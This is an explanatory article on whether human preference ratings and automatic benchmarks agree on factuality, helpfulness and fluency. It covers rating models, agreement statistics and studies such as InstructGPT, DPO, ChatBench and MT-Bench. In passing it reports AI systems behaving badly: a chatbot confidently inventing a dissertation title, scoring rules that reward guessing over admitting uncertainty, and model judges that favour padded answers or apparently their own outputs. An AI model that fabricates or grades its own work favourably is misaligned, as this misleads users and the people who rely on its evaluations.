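# Whether human preference ratings and automatic benchmarks agree on factuality, helpfulness and fluency

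## What is compared, and what it means for two measures to agree

Developers, buyers and researchers have two broad ways to judge the replies of language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. People can read the replies and vote for the better of two, score each one, or mark the errors. Or the replies can be scored with a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with an automatic scoring rule. Human judgement is slow and expensive, so benchmarks often replace it, but this is safe only where the two agree. Whether they agree may well depend on the quality being judged, because a reader can easily see that a sentence is clumsy but may be unable to tell that it is false.

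### Factuality, helpfulness and fluency

In May 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked several chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation, and they reported the replies in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, replied that Kalai had completed it at Carnegie Mellon University in 2002 under the title "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning". The reply is grammatical and gives a title, as the question asked, along with a year and a university. The university is right, but Kalai finished in 2001, and the dissertation is called *Probabilistic and on-line methods in machine learning*.

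From here on, factuality means whether the claims in an answer are true of the world. The dissertation answer makes three claims and gets one right, so its score depends on whether the scorer counts claims or whole answers. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) defines factuality as correctness against established outside sources, and hallucination as output that conflicts with the model's training data or the user's input. Suppose a model whose training data stop in September 2023 is asked where the latest Summer Olympics were held, and it answers Tokyo. That answer has been false since the Paris Games of 2024, but it is not a hallucination under this definition because it matches the training data. Other writers, including Kalai and colleagues, use "hallucination" for any plausible falsehood, so a benchmark's name doesn't reliably show which of the two it measures.

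Helpfulness is how well an answer serves what the user asked for. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, wrote that a helpful model should "help the user solve their task" and listed honesty as a separate aim. Researchers can measure helpfulness by asking raters or by looking at what users then achieve, and the two measures can disagree. A rater who did not look up the dissertation would probably mark the answer as helpful, but a user who copied the title into a bibliography would find that it was not.

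Raters can also disagree when no fact is in dispute. In *HELM Instruct*, Zhang, Mai and colleagues (2024) compare a two-sentence answer about smelly gym shoes with a long list of steps, and point out that a reader could reasonably prefer either. They therefore have evaluators score helpfulness, understandability, completeness, conciseness and harmlessness separately, each from 1 to 5. A preference rating, which is a person's judgement that one answer is better than another or a single score for overall quality, combines these qualities without recording which one decided the result.

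Fluency is whether the text is grammatical and natural, regardless of its content. Two example strings from Kalai and colleagues show that it is separate from factuality. "Greatings. How kan eye help?" is not fluent but contains no false claim, while "There are 3 L's in SPELL" is fluent but false.

### Three kinds of automatic score

The simplest benchmarks use a fixed answer key, and a program checks whether each answer matches it. This suits questions with one or a few correct answers, such as those in MMLU, a multiple-choice test that covers 57 subjects. The usual rule gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong one, a blank or an "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues object that this rule rewards guessing. Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 questions out of 100. The first answers "I don't know" to the rest and scores 60. The second guesses the rest, gets 10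 more right and scores 70, but also gives 30 false answers. So an answer key measures how often a model can produce the right answer, which is related to factuality but not the same.

For tasks with many acceptable answers, an older method compares the model's text with one or more reference texts, usually written by people. BLEU and ROUGE, the best-known examples, count shared words and short runs of words. BERTScore instead compares numerical representations of the words, so a synonym can earn some credit. In *Lecture 12* of a Stanford course on language processing, Hashimoto shows how counting words can fail. The question is whether a student is enjoying the lectures, and the reference answer is "Heck yes!" The reply "Yup." scores 0, while "Heck no!" scores 0.67. Longer texts have the same problem. Zhang and colleagues note that if the reference suggests sport for the weekend and the model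 suggests dinner with friends, the overlap will be very low even though dinner is a reasonable suggestion. They say such scores might work for translation and summarisation, where good answers resemble one another. Hashimoto considers them not ideal even for translation, and progressively worse as the task becomes more open-ended.

The third option is a model judge, a language model that scores or compares other models' answers. In the common pairwise version, the judge is given a request and two answers and chooses between them. The order of the answers can affect that choice, so Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, run each comparison twice with the order reversed, and record a tie if the judge does not pick the same model both times. Comparing every pair of models in both orders takes m × n × (n − 1) verdicts for n models on m prompts, according to Gao, Liu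 and colleagues (2025) in *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference*. For 10 models and 500 prompts, that is 45,000 verdicts, compared with 5,000 if each answer is graded alone. Some benchmarks reduce the number of comparisons by comparing every model with one fixed opponent.

A model judge needs no reference text, which makes it attractive for open-ended questions. But unless someone supplies the right answer or lets the judge search for it, its verdict on Kalai's dissertation depends on what the model retained from training. Hashimoto also warns that judges may be influenced by an answer's length or favour text from their own model.

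### Single answers and whole models

Two measures can agree about answers or about models. Answer-level agreement is how often their verdicts match on the same answer or pair of answers. Model-level agreement is how closely their rankings of the same models match, once each measure's verdicts on many answers have been combined into one score per model.

These can differ widely. In one example, people compare answers from models A and B and prefer A in 70% of cases. An automatic judge evaluates the same pairs and matches each human verdict with probability 0.7. The expected counts over 1,000 comparisons are as follows.

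| | Judge prefers A | Judge prefers B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People prefer A | 490 | 210 | 700 |
| People prefer B | 90 | 210 | 300 |
| Total | 580 | 420 | 1,000 |

The judge prefers A in 58% of comparisons (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). Given enough data, it ranks the two models correctly, even though 30% of its verdicts are wrong. The wrong verdicts partly cancel, because some that should have gone to B go to A. But they still shrink A's lead over an even split from 20 percentage points to 8, and a smaller lead takes more data to establish. Han and Kim count a lead as significant when it exceeds 1.96 standard errors (a standard error is the typical size of the sampling error in an average). By that rule, the expected lead becomes significant after about 20 human votes or about 150 verdicts from the judge.

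All of this assumes that the judge is equally likely to make a mistake whichever model wrote the better answer. If all 300 mistakes instead fell on pairs where people preferred A, perhaps because A writes tersely and the judge favours length, the judge would prefer A in only 400 of the 1,000 comparisons. It would rank the models the wrong way round while still agreeing with people on 70% of pairs, and more data would only make the wrong ranking look firmer. *JuStRank* (Gera, Boni and colleagues, 2025) raises this objection to testing judges on isolated pairs. Such tests ignore which model wrote which answer, so they miss a bias for or against a particular model.

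Which level matters depends on the use. A judge that errs on 30% of pairs can be good enough for choosing between two models, provided its errors don't favor either model, but not for checking whether a particular dissertation title is real.

### From votes to ratings

With many models, raw win rates mislead, because some models will have faced stronger opponents than others. The Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, gives each model a single rating and predicts each comparison from the gap between two ratings. If A has rating a and B has rating b, then on the scale that chess players use

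P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((b − a)/400)).

For a 100-point lead, the power of ten is 10^(−0.25), or 0.562, so the higher-rated model should win 1/1.562, or 64%, of the time. The formula can also be solved for the lead. The human preference of 70% in the example corresponds to a lead of 147 points, and the judge's 58% to a lead of 56.

To fit the model, a program searches for the ratings that make all the observed votes together most probable. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023) post describes switching to this method from the Elo system on Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors vote between the answers of two anonymous models. Elo, which comes from chess, adjusts ratings after every game and gives recent games more weight. This suits players who improve, but most models stay the same from one vote to the next, and LMSYS wanted steadier ratings. LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, the software that the site's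 successor company released for its leaderboards, still fits a Bradley–Terry model, extended with style control, which adjusts for answer length and formatting.

LMSYS counted a tie as half a win and half a loss, which pulls the two models' ratings together. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, doubt that a tie is evidence of equal ability. They conjecture that it more often reflects an easy question, which any model could have answered. A more basic limit is that the ratings are purely relative, so adding 100 points to every model's rating would change no prediction. As Zhang and colleagues point out, a rating of 1,162 does not show whether the model hallucinates 1% of the time or 50%.

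Researchers also use preference ratings to train models, which they call preference optimisation. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), as Ouyang and colleagues describe it, people first write good answers for the model to imitate. They then compare the model's own outputs, and these comparisons train a reward model to predict which answer people would prefer. An algorithm then adjusts the language model to maximise the reward model's score, usually minus a penalty for drifting too far from the starting point. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, needs no separate reward model. It trains the language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, with a frozen copy of the starting model as the baseline. In effect, it fits a Bradley–Terry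 model in which an answer's rating reflects how much more probable training has made that answer. RLHF therefore optimises predicted approval, while DPO optimises the likelihood of the choices people made. Neither objective has a term for truth, so factuality affects training only to the extent that it affects which answers people prefer.

### Correlation, and agreement beyond chance

A correlation coefficient summarises how closely two sets of scores move together, from −1 for exact opposition to 1 for a perfect match. For example, suppose four models have human ratings of 1,000, 1,100, 1,200 and 1,300, and benchmark scores of 10, 20, 30 and 100. Pearson's correlation measures how nearly the points lie on a straight line, and is 0.89 here because the last benchmark score jumps. Spearman's rho converts the scores to ranks first, and is 1 because the two orders are identical. Kendall's tau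 is the number of pairs of models that both measures put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. It is also 1. If the benchmark swapped the top two models, rho would fall to 0.8, while tau would fall to 0.67 because five pairs would be in the same order and one reversed. A rho from one paper and a tau from another are therefore not directly comparable.

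The choice of models matters at least as much. Adding six weak models that both measures rank correctly at the bottom raises tau from 0.67 to 0.96, even though the benchmark still has the top two in the wrong order. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) argues that high correlations are generally easier to reach with more, and more varied, systems, whereas practitioners often need to separate a few good ones. One remedy, from Gao and colleagues, is a version of tau that counts only pairs of models whose human ratings are close, but not too close for the human votes to separate.

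Correlations between two measures can be computed over individual answers instead of models. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) computes rho and tau among the competing answers to each question, then averages over questions. Readers need to check what each data point represents before treating a correlation as model-level agreement.

A high correlation also doesn't guarantee matching verdicts. If a judge gives every answer exactly one point less than a human rater does, the correlation is 1, but the two never give the same score. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) therefore tests judges first for correlation and then with Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance. Kappa is the observed agreement minus the agreement expected by chance, divided by one minus the chance agreement. In the table above, the observed agreement is 0.70. Two raters who picked A 70%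 and 58% of the time, without regard to the answers, would be expected to agree on 53.2% of the pairs (0.7 × 0.58 + 0.3 × 0.42 = 0.532). Kappa is then (0.70 − 0.532)/(1 − 0.532), or about 0.36.

Kappa can be low despite high agreement when one label dominates, as "true" does where errors are rare. Suppose two fact-checkers label 100 answers. They both mark 90 as true, and each marks a different five of the remaining ten as false. They agree on 90% of the answers, but kappa is −0.05, because chance alone would produce 90.5% agreement at those rates. Gwet's AC1 uses the same formula with a different estimate of chance agreement, which shrinks as one label becomes more dominant. Here that estimate is 9.5%, so AC1 is 0.89. Neither number is clearly wrong, because the checkers agreed about most of the answers but never agreed that an answer was false.

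## How people are asked to judge model answers

Any comparison between human ratings and a benchmark depends on what the researchers asked the raters to do. The same person might give an answer 4 out of 5 on its own, prefer a second answer when shown the two side by side, and change their mind again after spending ten minutes checking both with a search engine.

### Comparing two answers or rating one

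Visitors to Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, can choose either of two answers, declare a tie or judge both bad (*The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, 2026). The site then reveals which models wrote the answers. This is easy for visitors, who don't need a fixed idea of what a 4 out of 5 looks like and can vote on quite small differences. But the votes and the ratings built from them are only relative. A choice between two excellent answers looks the same in the data as a choice between two mediocre ones, unless the visitor judges both bad.

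Rating one answer at a time records how good a rater thinks each answer is, but it captures small differences less well than comparing answers directly. Two good answers may both get a 5 even if every reader would prefer the same one. Raters also use the scale differently, so one might give a 3 to an answer that another would give a 4.

Developers mostly train models on comparisons between replies, assuming these give better data than separate ratings. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, tested that assumption on 720 dialogues from a dataset released by Anthropic, each with two candidate replies. They recruited 33 people from a graduate computer science course and had two of them judge each item. Each person judged the same material in two formats at different times. In one, they rated each reply from 1 to 5. In the other, they picked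 the better reply, or neither, and said how much better it was.

People agreed with one another about equally whether they rated replies or compared them in pairs. Weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones, was 0.48 for the ratings and 0.43 for the pairwise scores. Dsouza and Kovatchev also turned the ratings into preferences by subtracting one reply's rating from the other's. Kappa for which reply was better was then 0.38 for the ratings and 0.40 for the pairwise scores. They found no evidence that comparisons are easier or less ambiguous than ratings.

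But the same person often gave different verdicts in the two formats, and only 60% of preferences matched. Most of the changes were to or from "no preference", while reversals made up 12% of cases. The items that divided people also changed with the format. Dsouza and Kovatchev called an item ambiguous if its two raters were at least three points apart, and the overlap between the ambiguous items in the two formats was 0.25, where 1 would mean identical sets. They conclude that the formats may measure related but different things. That may be right, but each person did each format only once, so it is unclear how many verdicts would have changed if people had repeated the same format. Dsouza and Kovatchev also deliberately left "quality" undefined, and experts with a precise rubric might behave differently.

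### One overall score or several

HELM Instruct takes the opposite approach to Arena's and gives every answer five separate scores. Evaluators give each score by answering a multiple-choice question whose options correspond to the points on the scale. Zhang and colleagues used this method to evaluate four models from 2023 on up to 100 instructions from each of seven sets. Crowdworkers from Amazon Mechanical Turk and Scale AI scored the answers, as did two models, GPT-4 and Claude v1.3. Two people on each platform rated each answer.

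Scoring each criterion separately shows differences that a single vote would hide. GPT-4 was strongest on helpfulness and completeness, while Claude v1.3 had the highest averages for understandability and harmlessness, often by a narrow margin. Separate scores also show when a criterion no longer distinguishes well between models. All the evaluators rated many of the models close to perfect on understandability, the criterion nearest to fluency. The model judges gave 5 out of 5 for it in most cases, whereas people gave lower scores more often. This leaves little variation for a correlation to measure, and evaluators disagreed most on understandability and conciseness.

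The five scores don't show which answer a reader would choose, because the reader may care a lot about completeness and little about brevity. None of the five measures factuality, so, like the Arena ratings that Zhang and colleagues criticized, they don't show how often a model hallucinates. HELM Instruct is now out of date as a ranking of models, and the wider HELM software entered maintenance mode on June 1, 2026, according to Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)*.

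A comparison can also focus on one quality. For *SlopBench*, Roongta, Gaddipati and Huynh (2026) built an arena where visitors see two texts and pick the "sloppier" one, meaning the one that reads more like mass-produced AI prose. After 142 to 181 recorded games per model, they considered the ranking still too noisy to confirm or contradict their automatic scores.

### Who judges, for how long, and with what sources

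Crowdworkers are available in large numbers, and researchers can train and screen them. For HELM Instruct, Zhang and colleagues began with 19 Mechanical Turk workers who had done well in an earlier study. They kept the 16 whose scores were within one point of the researchers' own more than 85% of the time on a 17-example test. Such a test catches careless workers, but it also selects people who read the criteria as the researchers do. It is also fairly easy to pass, since a worker who always answered 3 would be within one point on every example the researchers had marked 2, 3 or 4.

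Arena's visitors ask their own questions, so they know what they wanted, while a crowdworker has to guess. But visitors choose to use the site and to vote, so they may not resemble other users. Someone who asks a question because they don't know the answer will also find it hard to tell if the reply is false.

Experts can spot such errors in their own field, but they cost more and may value detail that most users don't want. Researchers sometimes need them anyway when the material is difficult. In pilot runs for *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025), a study of people working with chatbots, college mathematics was too hard for most participants, who tended to accept the chatbot's first answer without much discussion. If such participants rated answers, they would be rating how plausible the answers looked.

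The time raters spend on each answer also limits what they can check. Zhang and colleagues paid Mechanical Turk workers $0.76 for two sets of ratings, which they converted to $22.80 an hour by assuming that a worker rates one answer a minute. A minute is enough to see whether advice about campfires is clear and complete, but a rater who thought to look for Adam Kalai's dissertation in a library catalogue would probably need longer.

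Without time and sources, raters have to judge factuality from memory and from how the answer sounds. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work which found that a person's judgement of an answer's correctness agrees almost perfectly with their judgement of its overall quality. This may be because people prefer correct answers or because they infer correctness from a good general impression, and the ratings alone cannot separate the two explanations. Some protocols therefore include checking in the task. Crowdworkers mark individual factual mistakes, translators mark individual translation errors, or raters split an answer into claims and check each against a source.

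### How far people agree with one another

Disagreement among people limits how often any automatic score can match their judgments. Suppose 70% of readers prefer answer A to answer B. An automatic judge that picks A will match a randomly chosen reader 70% of the time, and no judge can do better on that pair. Two randomly chosen readers will agree only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). So a model judge can agree with people more often than they agree with one another, even if it detects nothing that they miss.

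Noise in ratings also limits how closely a measure can correlate with them. If two raters' scores correlate at 0.5 and differ only by independent noise of equal size, a perfect measure of what they share would correlate with either rater at only √0.5, or about 0.71. The limit rises to 0.82 for the average of the two raters and approaches 1 as more raters are added. The HELM Instruct results fit this pattern. On single answers, GPT-4's scores correlated with Mechanical Turk ratings at 0.66 and with Scale ratings at 0.56. After averaging over each set of instructions, the correlations were 0.85 and 0.90.

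Averaging ratings works well only when raters disagree at random. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) separates this random variation from systematic variation, and traces disagreement to the data, the task and the annotators. If half of readers want detail and the other half want brevity, the average over enough of them will be stable but won't reflect what either group wants.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues measured how often people disagreed in two preference datasets. For MultiPref, four people compared each of about 10,000 pairs of answers. For HelpSteer2, three to five people scored the overall helpfulness of both answers in each of about 12,000 pairs, and the researchers took the difference between a person's two scores as that person's preference. They called a pair diverging if people disagreed about which answer was better, unless everyone was indifferent or had only a slight preference. In MultiPref,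 39% of pairs diverged, and weighted kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.27. In HelpSteer2, 24% diverged and weighted kappa was 0.39. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, at least one person found the first answer significantly better and at least one other found the second significantly better. The original public release of HelpSteer2 left out pairs with high disagreement, which made people appear to agree more than they had.

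The researchers then read a sample of diverging pairs and identified ten sources of disagreement. A pair can have several, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Source of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear request, with two valid readings | 20% | 22% |
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
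| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal because the model lacks the ability | 4% | 4% |
| One answer complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Both refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Hallucinations, broken output and other errors | 14% | 24% |

Zhang, Wang and colleagues argue that most disagreement reflects individual preference, not carelessness. Sorting the disagreements by cause also took judgement, and their annotators reached kappas of only 0.59 and 0.58 when they labelled new examples. Still, length was the most common cause in both datasets by a clear margin. Errors caused far less disagreement, but they weren't necessarily rare, because raters disagree over an error only if some of them notice it or mind it more than others.

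Researchers found that model judges consistently picked a winner even when people disagreed about which of two answers was better. As a result, a model could lose points for refusing an unsafe request or asking for clarification of an unclear one.

Raters can agree even less when the question is partly about style. Roongta and colleagues cite work by Shaib and colleagues in which raters judged whether texts were "AI slop", a label that covers both content and style. Kappa between pairs of raters ranged from −0.15 to 0.29, and AC1 from 0.12 to 0.42.

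In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) compared individual users' rankings of models with the ranking from everybody's votes. They used an early public set of Chatbot Arena votes and selected the 115 users, out of 13,383, who had voted at least 25 times. With Bradley–Terry ratings, the Spearman correlation between each user's ranking and the overall ranking averaged 0.04, and it was below 0.1 for 57% of these users. With Elo ratings, the average was 0.43. They conclude that the overall ranking is a poor guide for most users.

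Both 0.04 and 0.43 come from the same votes, so the difference between them is a reason for caution. The 20 models in the data make 190 possible pairs, but these users asked an average of 59 different questions each, so a typical user never saw most of the pairs. A Bradley–Terry fit can be very unreliable with so few votes, and in principle it gives an infinite rating to a model that won its only contest. Elo starts every model at 1,000 and changes its rating by less than 32 points per vote, which keeps rarely seen models near the middle.

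Gârbacea and colleagues instead suggest that the gap arises because Elo smooths real differences between users toward the aggregate. But each user's Elo ratings use only that user's votes, so a correlation of 0.43 with the crowd has to come from votes that tend to agree with the crowd. The correlation of 0.04 probably reflects sparse data more than taste. There is still some evidence of stable differences between users. Predicting each user's ratings from their topics and writing style gave an error 35% lower for Elo, and 12% lower for Bradley–Terry, than predicting the average ratings for everyone. However, this result rests on 18 users, whose results also guided the choice of settings, and users who ask about different topics could favour different models without differing in taste.

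### Measuring what users achieve

A study can give people a task and check whether they get it right, instead of asking for their preferences. Chang and colleagues did this with 396 multiple-choice questions from MMLU that had passed a check for errors. The questions covered mathematics at three levels, conceptual physics and moral scenarios. The study recruited 650 US workers through Prolific, a site for finding study participants. Each worker answered three questions alone and then nine with the help of a chatbot, either GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B. Half of the workers, chosen at random, tried each of the nine alone before using the chatbot, and the other half could use it immediately. All workers earned $5.00 plus $0.10 per correct answer. Including two pilots, the project collected 7,336 conversations.

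The researchers also put every question to each model 50 times without a user. In the letter-only version, the model had to reply with a single letter, as on many leaderboards. In the free-text version, it saw the question and options and could answer as it liked, and GPT-4o then extracted its choice. On high school mathematics, GPT-4o scored 49% in the letter-only version, after five worked examples, and 85% in free text. Letter-only scores differed from the accuracy of users working with the same model by 21 percentage points on average, and free-text scores by 10.

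The table gives the free-text scores for users who could consult the chatbot immediately. The two "user alone" columns differ because different people worked with each model.

| Subject | User alone (GPT-4o group) | GPT-4o alone | User with GPT-4o | User alone (Llama group) | Llama alone | User with Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary mathematics | 78% | 99% | 92% | 81% | 88% | 86% |
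| High school mathematics | 41% | 85% | 70% | 45% | 64% | 62% |
| College mathematics | 28% | 73% | 52% | 40% | 41% | 46% |
| Conceptual physics | 55% | 97% | 84% | 46% | 62% | 67% |
| Moral scenarios | 73% | 72% | 79% | 79% | 49% | 72% |

Averaged over subjects, GPT-4o led Llama by 25 points when the models worked alone. The lead fell to 9 points among users who had immediate access to a model and to 5 among those who first tried the question themselves. Across individual questions, the models' free-text accuracy had a correlation of about 0.45 with the accuracy of people using them. If the two had been the same quantity, measurement error would have lowered the correlation only to between 0.88 and 0.94. Adding the accuracy of people working without a model to the prediction raised the correlation only to 0.55 or 0.63, depending on the condition.

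Chang and colleagues conclude that a model's accuracy alone does not predict what users achieve with it. This is fair for single questions and for the size of the gap between the two models. But GPT-4o was ahead in all five subjects, both with and without immediate-access users, so the benchmark would have told a buyer which model was better. Two models are too few to show whether a benchmark would also rank a longer list correctly.

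Much of the loss occurred before the model answered. The researchers examined more than 300 conversations in which the user ended up wrong on a question that GPT-4o always got right alone. The model had given the correct answer in only 36% of them, no clear answer in 43%, and a wrong answer in 21%. Users often asked a related question or left out a number that the problem needed. Only 34% of conversations followed the pattern assumed in benchmarking, where the user passes on the question nearly word for word, the model answers, and the user submits that answer. The study contributed to this by blocking copying and pasting. The researchers wanted to imitate people who have a question in their heads, but a student with a worksheet could paste the question in.

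Users also corrected the models. Those who tried a question before using the chatbot went on, with its help, to correct 54% of their wrong answers and change 10% of their right answers to wrong ones. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2026) reanalysed the data and estimated that GPT-4o raised people's accuracy by 24 points and Llama by 16, with overlapping margins of error. They report that people with either model did better than people alone, and people with GPT-4o also did better than GPT-4o alone.

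That last comparison depends on the choice of benchmark. Riedl and Weidmann put the models' accuracy at 71% for GPT-4o and 39% for Llama, which match the letter-only averages in ChatBench when subjects are weighted by their number of questions. The free-text averages are 87% and 64%. Users with GPT-4o reached about 78%, so they were more accurate than the model when it could give only a letter, but less accurate than the model when it could write out an answer. Users with Llama reached 69% to 73%, which is higher than the model's accuracy in both formats.

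The result also depends on the user. Riedl and Weidmann estimated each person's ability to solve problems alone and with a model. The two abilities correlated at 0.64 among participants who had answered six questions alone, so the best solvers without a model were likely, but not certain, to remain the best with one.

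## InstructGPT, DPO and the shift from human raters to model judges

Researchers who train a model on human preferences have to show that people like the result better. OpenAI did this for InstructGPT in 2022 by paying people to compare answers. A year later, the DPO paper used GPT-4 for most of the comparisons and a small group of people to check GPT-4's judgments. Researchers can now also use ready-made benchmarks that their developers have already compared with human votes, usually on models other than the one being tested.

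### InstructGPT and its labellers

InstructGPT is a set of GPT-3 models, the largest with 175 billion parameters, that Ouyang and colleagues trained with RLHF. The researchers hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI, mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia who had done well on a screening test. These labellers wrote example answers and ranked sets of four to nine outputs to train the reward model. They then evaluated the finished models on prompts from customers whose data was not used in training, scoring each answer's overall quality from 1 to 7 and answering yes-or-no questions, such as whether it followed the instruction or made something up.

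Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included a few worked examples. They even preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to the full-size GPT-3. A second group of labellers, who had not supplied any training data, preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate, which suggests that the model had not simply learned the tastes of the first group. Labellers agreed with one another 73% of the time in the first group and 77% in the second.

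The researchers put helpfulness first in training, then asked labellers to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. They also measured truthfulness separately. On tasks such as summarising, where an answer should use only the supplied text, labellers found made-up information in 21% of InstructGPT's answers and 41% of GPT-3's, though this measures faithfulness to the supplied text rather than factuality.

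TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, comes closer to measuring factuality. Ouyang and colleagues report in the introduction that InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3. In the results, which use human ratings, they call the gains "small but significant", and the smallest InstructGPT model did slightly worse than a GPT-3 model of the same size. They thank two researchers in the acknowledgements for pointing out that TruthfulQA's automatic metrics had overstated the gains, which may explain the mismatch.

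RLHF also lowered scores on several standard benchmarks. The models did worse than GPT-3 on SQuAD and DROP, which test reading comprehension, on HellaSwag, which tests the choice of a plausible continuation, and on translation from French to English. To reduce these losses, the researchers mixed ordinary text from GPT-3's original training data into the reinforcement learning. The model then maximised

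average[r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))] + γ × average[log π(z)].

Here r is the reward model's score for answer y to prompt x, π is the probability that the model being trained gives to a text, and π₀ is the probability that the starting model gives to it. The β term penalises drift from the starting model. The added γ term rewards the model for still predicting ordinary text z well. Adding it reduced the performance losses on all the datasets and raised the HellaSwag score above GPT-3's, though scores on DROP, SQuAD and translation remained below GPT-3's. Raising β instead lowered the reward considerably and never fully restored the scores on DROP and SQuAD.

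Labellers liked the models about equally with and without the γ term, so their ratings did not reflect the benchmark losses or the recovery. Conversely, when Ouyang and colleagues trained two more copies of GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, large collections of standard language tasks, labellers preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN copy 78% of the time and to the T0 copy 79% of the time. The researchers attribute this partly to the collections favouring tasks that are easy to score. Classification and question answering made up about 18% of customers' requests, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. At least part of the disagreement between ratings and benchmarks therefore came from testing different tasks.

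### DPO and GPT-4 as a stand-in for people

In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) tested DPO on models with up to 6 billion parameters. In one test, GPT-4 chose between a model's summary of a Reddit post and one written by a person, shown in random order. It chose the DPO model's summary over the person's about 61% of the time. For a model trained with PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm that InstructGPT also used, the figure was 57%.

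The dialogue test used an Anthropic dataset of 170,000 conversations, each ending in two replies and a label showing which one a person preferred. GPT-4 compared a new reply with the preferred one and picked the more helpful. DPO was the only computationally efficient method that improved on the preferred replies. It did about as well as a compute-heavy method that generates 128 replies and keeps the one a reward model scores highest. Rafailov and colleagues treated that method as a rough substitute for PPO, citing their summary results and the fact that both optimise the same reward function. They also tried a publicly available PPO model, but could not get it to beat a base model with 2.8 billion parameters and no preference training.

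The DPO study checked GPT-4's judgments against those of 25 volunteers, mostly Stanford students in technical subjects, who each compared 25 pairs of summaries. One summary in every pair came from PPO at temperature 0, its best setting. (Temperature controls how random the word choice is.) The other came from DPO, from a model trained only to imitate human-written summaries, or from PPO at temperature 1, which wrote much worse summaries.

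GPT-4 judged the same pairs of summaries with two prompts. Under the simple prompt, it had to pick the summary that better covered the most important points. It favored long, repetitive summaries more than people did, so the researchers wrote a second prompt that also made concision a criterion.

| | DPO | Imitation only | PPO at temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human judgements | 272 | 122 | 199 |
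| Win rate, people | 58% | 43% | 17% |
| Win rate, GPT-4 with simple prompt | 47% | 27% | 13% |
| Win rate, GPT-4 with concise prompt | 54% | 32% | 12% |
| GPT-4 with simple prompt agrees with a person | 70% | 77% | 86% |
| GPT-4 with concise prompt agrees with a person | 67% | 79% | 85% |
| Two people agree | 65% | not measured | 87% |

Rafailov and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 is a reasonable proxy for human raters because it agreed with people about as often as people agreed with one another. That is fair for single pairs, but higher agreement did not bring a better estimate of the win rate. On the DPO pairs, GPT-4 agreed with people slightly more often with the simple prompt than with the concise one, yet its estimate was worse, putting DPO's win rate at 47% when people put it at 58%. With 272 judgements, 47% is within sampling error of an even split, so GPT-4 did not clearly pick the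 wrong winner, but a researcher who relied on it would have missed the improvement.

Much of the high agreement in the last column could also be due to chance. People and GPT-4 both rejected PPO at temperature 1 most of the time, and independent choices at those rates would match on about 75% of pairs.

The researchers used the concise prompt for their main results because its win rates were closer to people's. This was sensible, but the same votes can't then independently test the prompt. The human study also covered only summaries. In one dialogue example from their appendix, a user asks what 7 plus 2 is. The DPO model answers nine, then rambles about an invented "arithmetic-prefix method". The preferred reply in the dataset is "11", and GPT-4 chose it as the direct and accurate answer.

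### MT-Bench and the biases of model judges

A month after the DPO paper, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) made a broader case for model judges in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They wrote MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions, each with a follow-up, in eight categories such as writing, mathematics and coding. They compared GPT-4's judgments with about 3,000 expert votes and 3,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, and found that GPT-4 agreed with people more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another.

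They also tested whether the order of answers biased the judges. GPT-3.5 answered each question twice, and the judges compared the two answers in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times in 65% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 46% and Claude-v1 in 24%. This was a hard test, because even people could not always tell the answers apart. The researchers' remedy was to compare answers in both orders, as Han and Kim also do.

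To test whether judges favour longer answers, Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers containing a numbered list and added a reworded copy of the list, with no new information. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 preferred the padded version 91% of the time, and GPT-4 9% of the time. Some judges also seemed to favour their own answers. Compared with human votes, GPT-4 gave itself a 10% higher win rate and Claude-v1 gave itself a 25% higher one, but Zheng and colleagues considered the data too limited to establish whether the models favour themselves.

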